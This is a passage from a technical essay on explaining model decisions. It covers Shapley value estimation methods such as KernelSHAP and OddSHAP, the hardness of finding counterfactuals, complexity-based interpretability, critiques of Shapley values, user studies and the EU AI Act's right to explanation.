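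To bound the relative error, we replace $\varepsilon$ in the bound with $\varepsilon\phi_i$, as *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) points out. Estimating a score of one millionth to within 10% would then take about $7\cdot10^{14}$ samples. Arenas and colleagues prove that Shapley values of DNF formulas have no approximation scheme, and the scores in their proof are far smaller than that.

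An absolute error of 0.01 is usually small enough to find the features that matter most in a loan decision, but it can be too large for a long text. If a text has 500 words and the model's output lies between 0 and 1, the words' scores sum to at most 1, so the average score is at most 0.002.

Queries alone can't determine conditional SHAP, because it also depends on how the features are related. If income and home ownership always agree, the conditional score for the applicant's income falls from 11/24 to 1/4, although the model's outputs stay the same.

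### KernelSHAP and OddSHAP

In permutation sampling, a query affects the estimates for at most two features, the one just revealed and the next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses every query to estimate all the scores at once. It fits a linear function

$$g(S)=v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

to the values $v(S)$, under the constraint that $g(N)=v(N)$ for the full set $N$. The fit minimizes the squared error, with a weight for each set of size $s$:

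$$\sum_{S}w_{|S|}\bigl(v(S)-g(S)\bigr)^2,\qquad w_s=\frac{1}{s(n-s)\binom ns}.$$

The sum leaves out the empty set and the full set, where $g$ already matches $v$. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the coefficients of the best fit are the Shapley values. Van Batenburg gives a full proof for machine-learning models, because Lundberg and Lee's proof was incomplete.

For the lender, all six sets in the sum have the same weight, 1/6. No linear function matches $v$ on all of them, because the home and the guarantor can replace each other. The best fit has coefficients 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. For instance, it gives 5/6 for {1}, where the true value is 3/4.

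Computing the exact fit would require every $v(S)$, so KernelSHAP fits the function to a sample of sets. Many versions sample sets in pairs, each set $S$ together with its complement $\bar S$, because this greatly reduces the error in practice. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why it helps. In the Shapley formula, $v(S)$ and $v(\bar S)$ have equal weights with opposite signs, so we can write

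$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\bigl[v(S)-v(\bar S)\bigr].$$

Shapley values depend only on the differences between $v(S)$ and $v(\bar S)$, because anything that contributes equally to both cancels. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired sampling separates the part that cancels from the rest of the fit.

The OddSHAP method also fits interactions between features. For each set $T$ of interacting features, it uses a term that equals 1 if an even number of them are known and −1 if an odd number are. If $T$ has an even number of features, the term is the same whether the known features are $S$ or $\bar S$, so it cannot affect the Shapley values. OddSHAP can therefore ignore all interactions between an even number of features. With 100 features, there are still 161,700 possible interactions between three features, so it has to choose which ones to fit.

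OddSHAP first queries the model on pairs of complementary feature sets. It then fits boosted trees to the outputs and picks out the strongest interactions of odd size in those trees. Finally, it runs KernelSHAP's regression with these interactions added and computes the exact Shapley values of the fitted function. The regression uses about one term for every ten queries. If there are fewer than ten queries per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees, computed with TreeSHAP.

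Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with ten other methods on eight explanation tasks, with 30 predictions explained per task. The table gives the mean squared error in millionths for five of the tasks, at roughly 100 queries per feature. LeverageSHAP is an improved KernelSHAP, and RegressionMSR fits boosted trees and then uses sampling to correct their errors. The outputs have different scales across tasks, so errors are comparable only within a row.

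| Task | Features | Queries | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (language model) | 14 | 1,440 | 620 | 77 | 31 | 46 |
| Photographs (vision model) | 16 | 1,705 | 120 | 35 | 10 | 13 |
| House prices (boosted trees) | 15 | 1,722 | 5,300 | 340 | 13 | 0.51 |
| Breast cancer (boosted trees) | 30 | 2,281 | 110 | 32 | 300 | 4.2 |
| Health survey (boosted trees) | 79 | 5,864 | 3,500 | 620 | 240 | 58 |

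OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight tasks, 1.5, followed by RegressionMSR with 2.6. OddSHAP's advantage was clearest for boosted trees, and it was slightly less accurate than RegressionMSR for both neural networks. The comparison also favours trees, since measuring error requires exact scores, and for the tasks with 30 or more features, these were available only because TreeSHAP can compute them for boosted trees.

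Another method in the comparison assumes that features interact only in groups of four or fewer. Its error was 0.64 on the breast cancer data, lower than OddSHAP's, but 1,600 on the film reviews. Interactions between many features therefore seem to matter more in neural networks than in trees.

OddSHAP's estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the number of queries approaches $2^n$. This doesn't bound the error for a realistic number of queries, whereas Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of permutation sampling in advance. OddSHAP's regression also becomes slow when there are many queries, because its running time grows with the cube of their number.

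### Attribution for language models

To explain a language model's answer, we can treat the words or sentences of its input as features. The value $v(S)$ is then a number computed from the model's response to only the parts in $S$, such as the probability of its original answer. This is a form of baseline SHAP, with blanks as the reference.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested a method of this kind on inputs with up to 512 features, using between $2n\log_2n$ and $8n\log_2n$ queries for $n$ features.

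| Task | Model | Features | Queries at the highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 16,384–36,864 |
| Answering questions from Wikipedia articles | Llama-3.1-8B | 64–128 sentences | 3,072–7,168 |
| Answering questions about a paragraph | Llama-3-8B | 256–512 words | 16,384–36,864 |
| Matching images with captions | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words | 2,835–4,358 |

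ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, fits boosted trees to the model's responses and extracts the most important interactions. It builds on *SPEX* (Kang and colleagues, 2025), which needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features. In one test with 128 sentences, the most important three-feature interaction SPEX found consisted of the three sentences that people had marked as relevant. Butler and colleagues noticed that when several features interact strongly, smaller groups of the same features usually do too. Boosted trees find such patterns easily, and ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries.

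They measured accuracy by how well the fitted function predicts the model's responses to new random selections of the input, using $R^2$, the share of the variation explained. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than linear fits. They also cite earlier tests in which Shapley values had a negative $R^2$, meaning that adding up the scores predicted the responses worse than always guessing the average. Shapley values divide up one output and needn't predict others, so a negative $R^2$ doesn't mean that the scores were wrong. For the lender's rule, the applicant's scores happen to predict well, with an $R^2$ of 0.95.

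A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values either. A random selection from 512 words almost always contains between 200 and 312 of them, but Shapley values give equal weight to every set size, including sets with only a few words. A simple formula converts ProxySPEX's fitted function into Shapley values. When Fumagalli and colleagues tested essentially this method on short film reviews, its mean squared error was 0.00036, about eight times that of OddSHAP. For a text of 500 words, nobody can compute the exact Shapley values to check against.

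Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that this can violate local accuracy. The Shapley sums both add and subtract each intermediate $v(S)$, and these terms may not cancel if they come from different answers. Storing the first answer for each set and reusing it restores local accuracy, but the scores then depend on which answers the model happened to give.

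Permutation sampling avoids this difficulty. If we query the model once at each step of an order, each contribution is the difference between two consecutive outputs, so the contributions still add up to the last output minus the first. Averaging over many orders then estimates the Shapley values of the model's average output, with the same error bound.

Naudot and colleagues also study two methods that use fewer queries. The first removes features from the full input one at a time. For the lender's applicant, this gives 1/2 to income and zero to the home and the guarantor, because each of the latter two makes the other unnecessary. The second computes Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring features and keeps all features outside it. With 20 features and a window of five, this takes at most 512 queries instead of about a million. Both methods violate local accuracy, and the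 sliding window also violates symmetry.

*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour model, for which Shapley values of stored points are easy to compute. The scores are exact for the nearest-neighbour model, but they explain the language model only to the extent that the two models' predictions agree.

### Query limits on the smallest change

Suppose a lender's model has 100 yes/no features and accepts only one input, chosen at random. To tell a rejected applicant what would have to change, we have to find the accepted input. Querying any other input returns "reject" and rules out only that input. After a billion queries, the chance of having found the accepted input is still less than one in $10^{21}$, and finding it with certainty can take about $2^{100}$ queries.

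The Shapley values, by contrast, are easy to estimate. If the features are uniform and independent and the applicant differs from the accepted input in $d$ of them, every $v(S)$ is at most $2^{-d}$, and so is the absolute value of every score. A randomly chosen input typically differs in about 50 features, so all its scores are smaller than $10^{-14}$ in absolute value. Sampling will almost certainly return zero for each score, which is accurate to within $10^{-14}$ but doesn't help find the change.

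This limit comes entirely from the lack of access, since anyone who could read the model would see a list of 100 required values. It holds even if P = NP, because unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the answers to queries we haven't made.

The smallest change can be hard to find even for a monotone model, in which improving a feature never hurts. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) prove this with a similar hidden input in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who meets at least six of 30 criteria, and also anyone who meets all five criteria in one secret combination. An applicant who meets none can succeed by meeting any six. But there are 142,506 combinations of five, and an algorithm needs about 71,000 queries for an even chance of finding the secret one. Almost all the queries go into reducing the change from six criteria to five.

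Blanc and colleagues also give an algorithm that does much better on many monotone models. With 1,000 features, trying every change in order of size would mean testing 499,500 pairs. Their algorithm follows the applicant's path through a decision tree equivalent to the model. It uses queries to work out only the tests on that path, so it doesn't build the whole tree. If changing one feature reverses the decision, the path must test that feature, since otherwise the applicant would still reach the same leaf. A path with 20 tests leaves only 20 candidates for a single change. After each of these changes, the new input's path gives the candidates for a second change.

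The number of queries depends on the model's sensitivity $s$, the largest number of features, for any single input, that would each reverse the decision if changed alone. The lender's original rule has sensitivity 2, because someone with only an income would be accepted if they gained either a home or a guarantor. If the smallest change that reverses the decision has $k$ features, the algorithm needs $s^{O(k)}\log n$ queries, where $O(k)$ means at most a constant times $k$. Blanc and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. Their work is purely theoretical, and the constant in the exponent could make the algorithm slow in practice.

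The factor $\log n$ comes from changing many features at once. If a monotone model depends on only one of 1,000 features, we can change half of them, see whether the decision changes, and continue with the half that contains the relevant feature. This takes about ten queries, while changing one feature at a time can take almost a thousand.

### Searching for counterfactuals

Most programs that find counterfactuals by querying the model use heuristics, often evolutionary algorithms. CERTIFAI, for example, looks for inputs close to the original that get the desired decision. MOC keeps several objectives separate so users can see the trade-offs between them.

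A newer approach uses a language model to generate possible changes. Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets*, combines this with Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between promising candidates and ones it has rarely tried. At each step, the program selects a candidate and prompts the language model for five variations, each changing up to three features. It discards any that break the rules, for instance by altering a feature that the applicant can't change, and queries the classifier on the rest. It then uses the results to select the next candidate.

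Tabei tested the program on 400 rejected applications and similar cases from four datasets. With 30 calls to the language model and about 127 queries to the classifier, it found an average of 75 distinct counterfactuals per case. The random-search version of DiCE, an older program, found 21 with 10,000 queries. But DiCE took one second per case, compared with 232 for the new program, and its counterfactuals changed only about two features on average, compared with 4.2. Limiting each of the new program's suggestions to a single change reduced its average to 2.8 features, but it also reduced the number of counterfactuals to 53.

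One query can confirm that a counterfactual works. Showing that no smaller change works is much harder, and Tabei leaves theoretical guarantees to future work. Without access to the weights, we can't use the verifiers for neural networks, so we may have to try every smaller change. For 100 yes/no features, ruling out all changes of up to four features takes about 4.1 million queries. A numerical feature can have too many values to try, but for monotone models we only need to test the most favourable one.

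A failed search doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists. Tabei's program found none for five of the 400 cases, and DiCE found none for two. Two other programs in the comparison failed on almost all 400.

For language models, a contrastive explanation can be a set of prompt parts whose removal changes the output. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a search that scores the output for some property and looks for removals that push the score below a threshold. The search tries single parts first, then combinations, starting with those whose parts have the largest combined effects. This order can delay finding parts that substitute for each other, like the lender's home and guarantor, because removing either one alone has no effect.

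We can also ask a language model what would have changed its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds these self-generated counterfactuals unreliable. To test one, we have to submit the altered input in a new conversation, so that the model's earlier answer can't influence its decision.

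## Whether computational cost measures how interpretable a model is

People often call decision trees and linear models interpretable and neural networks black boxes. Barceló and colleagues proposed a way to make such claims provable. Their definition compares two families of models, A and B, on a question about a model's decisions, such as minimum change required. Family A is strictly more "c-interpretable" than family B for that question if answering it for A lies in some complexity class $K_1$, answering it for B is hard for a class $K_2$, and $K_1$ is strictly contained in $K_2$. If P ≠ NP, decision trees are therefore more c-interpretable than neural networks for minimum change required.

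There is a good argument for this definition. An explanation is useless if nobody can compute it, and a person who works through a model by hand is also carrying out a computation. If no fast algorithm can answer a question about large models, a person working by hand can't either. The definition also mostly agrees with common opinion. By this measure, trees are more interpretable than networks for smallest changes, smallest sufficient reasons and counting completions. Perceptrons are more interpretable than networks for the first two and equal to them for counting. Artelt and colleagues report a similar result by Alfano and colleagues on how many features can change without altering the decision. Answering this question takes polynomial time for trees and perceptrons and is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

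Low computational cost doesn't show that a person can interpret a model. An algorithm can quickly process a tree with a million leaves, which is far too many for a person to follow. Deterministic and decomposable circuits allow fast computation of exact Shapley values, but a circuit compiled from a neural network is probably no easier to read than the network. The definition also ranks families of models, not individual models, so a network with three neurons belongs to the hard family and a tree with $2^{51}$ leaves belongs to the easy one.

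Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how a formal notion, c-interpretability, correlates with folk wisdom about the subjective notion of interpretability. They don't present c-interpretability as definitive. Besides the focus on worst cases, they concede that their analysis covers only single decisions and that the ranking depends on which questions one picks.

### From one decision to the whole model

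Even among the simplest models, neither perceptrons nor trees are more interpretable overall. Perceptrons are more c-interpretable than trees for finding smallest sufficient reasons, but less so for counting completions.

The rankings change again when the question is about the whole model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set of features a global sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason for every input. Such a set must contain every feature that can change a decision, and those features alone are enough, so they form the only subset-minimal global sufficient reason. For the lender's rule, it is {1,2,3}.

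Because of this uniqueness, we don't have to search through exponentially many candidates, which is what makes smallest sufficient reasons so hard to find for single decisions. We only have to check, for each feature, whether changing it ever changes the decision. In a tree, we can compare pairs of leaves with opposite decisions and look for two inputs that differ only in that feature. In a linear classifier, this check is the dummy player problem, which is coNP-complete.

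In the table, a feature is necessary for a decision if it belongs to every sufficient reason, and redundant if it belongs to no subset-minimal sufficient reason. It is globally necessary or globally redundant if the same holds for every input. Pi-2 problems are Sigma-2 problems with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

| Question | Tree, one decision | Tree, global | Linear, one decision | Linear, global | Network, one decision | Network, global |
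|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Sigma-2-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is a feature redundant? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Pi-2-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is a feature necessary? | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
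| Counting completions | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

One entry differs from the summary by Bassan and colleagues, who describe checking whether a feature is redundant in a single decision as hard for trees. Their hardness result is for decision diagrams. For a tree, we can list all the subset-minimal contrastive reasons and check whether the feature appears in any of them.

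Four of the five global questions are in the same complexity class for linear classifiers as for neural networks. This counts against the view that linear models are more interpretable, but less than it seems to, because here too the questions stop being hard for linear models when the weights are small whole numbers, while they stay hard for networks.

A subset-minimal global sufficient reason may also be of little use. Most trained models give every feature at least some influence, so the only such reason is often the full list of features.

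### Allowing exceptions

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) get smaller global explanations by letting them hold with some probability instead of always. Suppose we draw an input $x$ from the population, keep its features outside a set $S$, and redraw the features in $S$ from inputs that match $x$ on the kept features. Let $v(S)$ be the probability that the decision changes. The set $S$ is a global $\delta$-contrastive reason if $v(S)\ge\delta$.

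For the lender, with uniform independent features, the values are:

| $S$ | {2} or {3} | {2,3} | {1} | {1,2} or {1,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 4/32 | 6/32 | 12/32 | 14/32 | 15/32 |

This function is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers $v$. It is also submodular, meaning that a feature adds less to a larger set. The home, for example, adds 4/32 to the empty set, 2/32 to {1} and 1/32 to {1,3}.

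To see why, let $p$ be the probability of acceptance given the kept features. Redrawing the others, which form the set $S$, changes the decision with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of the decision given the kept features. So $v(S)$ is twice the average variance that remains when we know only those features. Enlarging $S$ means knowing fewer features, which can't reduce this average, so $v$ is monotone under any distribution. If the features are independent, we can split the variance into one share for each set of interacting features. $v(S)$ is then twice the total of the shares for sets that include at least one member of $S$. The larger $S$ is, the fewer shares a new feature can add.

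Neither property holds in general for a single decision. For example, if someone has an income and a guarantor but no home, redrawing only the guarantor leads to rejection with probability 1/2. Redrawing the home as well lowers this probability to 1/4, because she might gain a home.

Monotonicity lets us find a subset-minimal reason as before, by dropping features one at a time while $v$ stays at or above $\delta$. Once dropping any single remaining feature would bring $v$ below $\delta$, dropping more would too, because $v$ is monotone. Without monotonicity, dropping two features together might still keep $v$ at or above $\delta$.

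If $v$ is submodular, a greedy method can approximate the smallest reason by starting with no features and repeatedly adding the one that raises $v$ most. Suppose the smallest reason has $k$ features and the current set falls short of $\delta$ by $g$. Adding all $k$ would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, they add no more together than the sum of what each adds alone, so at least one of them closes $g/k$ or more. Each greedy step therefore leaves at most $1-1/k$ of the gap. A 1982 theorem by Wolsey uses this to show that the result exceeds the minimum size by at most a logarithmic factor. For the lender and $\delta=0.4$, the method picks income and then the home or the guarantor. Two features is the minimum here, because no single feature is enough.

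Bassan and colleagues show that, for a fixed dataset, the dropping method takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to evaluate. They also prove that, if the features are independent, the adding method finds a global contrastive reason for networks and tree ensembles that is at most about $\ln|D|$ times as large as the smallest, where $|D|$ is the number of records. For sufficient reasons, $v$ has increasing returns instead, and the guarantee is weaker.

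For a single decision, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation factor unless P = NP, even with one record. If the input is all zeros and the record is all ones, copying a subset of the record's features can produce any input. An algorithm with a guaranteed factor would have to find a set of features that changes the decision whenever one exists, so it would solve satisfiability.

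Two details weaken this contrast, though they don't remove it. With a fixed dataset, $v$ depends only on the model's decisions for the recorded inputs, so a small tree and a network with a billion parameters are equally c-interpretable. Also, a dataset has exactly independent features only if it contains every combination of the values that occur. With 20 yes/no features that vary, it needs at least $2^{20}$ records, about a million, so trying all $2^{20}$ sets of features already takes time polynomial in the number of records. The greedy guarantee is more useful for a single tree with independent features, where we can compute $v$ from pairs of leaves without a dataset.

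### Do Shapley values mislead?

An exact explanation that is fast to compute can still highlight the wrong features. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values do this. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value, that a relevant one can have a value of zero, and that both can happen in the same decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that features can be misranked in functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

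We can get the same effect by adding one feature to the lender's rule. Suppose savings count as an alternative to a home or a guarantor, so the rule is $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$ OR $x_4$). The rule rejects an applicant who has only an income. The only subset-minimal sufficient reason is {2,3,4}, the three things she lacks, so her income is irrelevant.

Now compute its Shapley value. If $k$ of the other features are still unknown when we reveal her income, the probability of acceptance rises from $\tfrac12(1-2^{-k})$ to $1-2^{-k}$. Each $k$ from 0 to 3 is equally likely, so the score is

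$$\tfrac14\left(0+\tfrac14+\tfrac38+\tfrac7{16}\right)=\tfrac{17}{64}.$$

The scores must add up to −28/64, which leaves −15/64 for each missing feature. Income has the largest absolute score.

One could reply that the score is positive because her income raised her chance of acceptance, and that it would be odd to report otherwise. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects this defence, arguing that an irrelevant feature also plays no role in changing the decision. The defence seems reasonable in this example, since she does need to keep her income to get the loan after gaining a home.

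The defence fails in other cases. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who have exactly one of four kinds of credit, and accepts those with more than one kind only if they also have a guarantor. An applicant with no credit and no guarantor is rejected. Any one kind of credit would get her accepted, but having a guarantor doesn't matter for her. Yet all five scores are negative, and the missing guarantor's is the largest in magnitude, at −23/160 compared with −18/160 for each missing kind of credit.

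The guarantor's score comes from applicants with several kinds of credit, for whom a guarantor matters. Shapley values average over such people, whereas sufficient and contrastive reasons start from this applicant and identify what would keep or change her decision. The score is a correct average, but it would mislead someone who used it to decide what to fix.

The critics themselves now blame the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problems entirely to the usual choices of $v$, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley values while warning that scores not based on them can also give unsatisfactory results. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) lists properties that a better value function should have, the main one being that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores should also work for classes that aren't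 numbers.

A simple function with both properties sets $v(S)=1$ if $S$ is a sufficient reason and $v(S)=0$ otherwise. In the example with savings, income then scores 0 and the three missing features score 1/3 each. In the example with four kinds of credit, the guarantor scores 0 and each kind of credit scores 1/4.

This repair makes the scores harder to compute. For networks, even evaluating $v(S)$ once is coNP-complete. For trees, $v(S)$ is easy to evaluate, but computing the scores is #P-hard. Given any graph, we can build a tree, much like the one for dominating sets, whose subset-minimal contrastive reasons are the graph's edges. The tree's sufficient reasons are then the graph's vertex covers, and we can recover the number of covers from the scores for a series of slightly larger graphs. So the standard scores are easy to compute for trees partly because they ignore relevance.

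### Is the smallest change the right one?

Smallest contrastive reasons are also problematic, because a single decision can have a huge number of them. Under the rule "accept if at least 51 of 101 features equal 1", an applicant with 41 ones needs ten more, and there are about 75 billion ways to choose them from the other 60 features. If a program reports only one of these, the choice is arbitrary and may include a change she can't make, such as becoming younger.

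People also disagree about which changes are small. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a study in which 43 participants compared pairs of counterfactuals. The researchers used the answers to learn how difficult each participant considered each feature to change. A distance measure that weighted features by this difficulty predicted the preferred counterfactual with 84.37% accuracy and matched preferences 34% better than standard measures such as unweighted distance. These personal weights are easy to include for a tree, but for a linear classifier they turn an easy ranking into a knapsack problem.

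The smallest change that flips a decision usually lands just across the decision boundary, so it may stop working when the lender retrains the model. Artelt and colleagues describe a stricter version in which the altered input must get the desired decision from every model in a set of plausible variants. Finding such an input is NP-hard for ReLU networks. They also found no existing complexity results for counterfactuals that take causes into account, and call this gap alarming because people act on these explanations.

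### Experiments with people

Experiments don't clearly favour either feature-based or counterfactual explanations. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared several kinds of explanation for decisions about applications. Counterfactuals generally lowered participants' understanding of what the interface showed them. Understanding of the explanation differed between the feature-based and counterfactual conditions (z = −3.018, p = 0.0152). In written comments, eight participants called feature-based explanations helpful and six called counterfactuals helpful.

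*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four conditions: no explanation, feature importance scores, counterfactuals with exact values, and counterfactuals with ranges of values. Participants first saw cases with the model's prediction, then cases without the prediction or any explanation. A final block measured their trust. The experiment did not confirm the benefits that earlier work reported for counterfactuals with exact values.

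In their 2026 paper, however, Bassan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sufficient and contrastive explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour more than additive scores did. The results may depend on the task and on how the explanation is displayed. These experiments compare forms of explanation, not families of models, so they don't test whether c-interpretable models are easier for people to understand.

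### The legal right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It covers decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness, but excludes systems for critical infrastructure. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (SpringLex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

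It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before the rules that define high-risk systems apply. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and those for Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). But Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't postpone, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* likewise reports that the amendments leave dates they don't address unchanged. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the rules for those systems start to apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate 2030 deadline.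 A lender that keeps an old model might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86.

The article's wording doesn't require exact Shapley values or a smallest change, so hardness results don't make the article impossible to obey. A lender could report estimated scores, or any counterfactual that changes the decision. But it could also comply with a poor explanation, such as a change ten times as large as necessary.

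A law that required the smallest change would be practical for trees, for linear classifiers when changes to every feature count equally, and often for forests with a good solver. For large networks, neither the lender nor a regulator could generally confirm that a change was the smallest. Artelt and colleagues conclude that some applications may need optimal explanations, which would rule out some types of classifier. A less strict rule would require a working counterfactual and a proven lower bound on the smallest change. Verifiers and integer programs can often supply that bound even when they run out of time.
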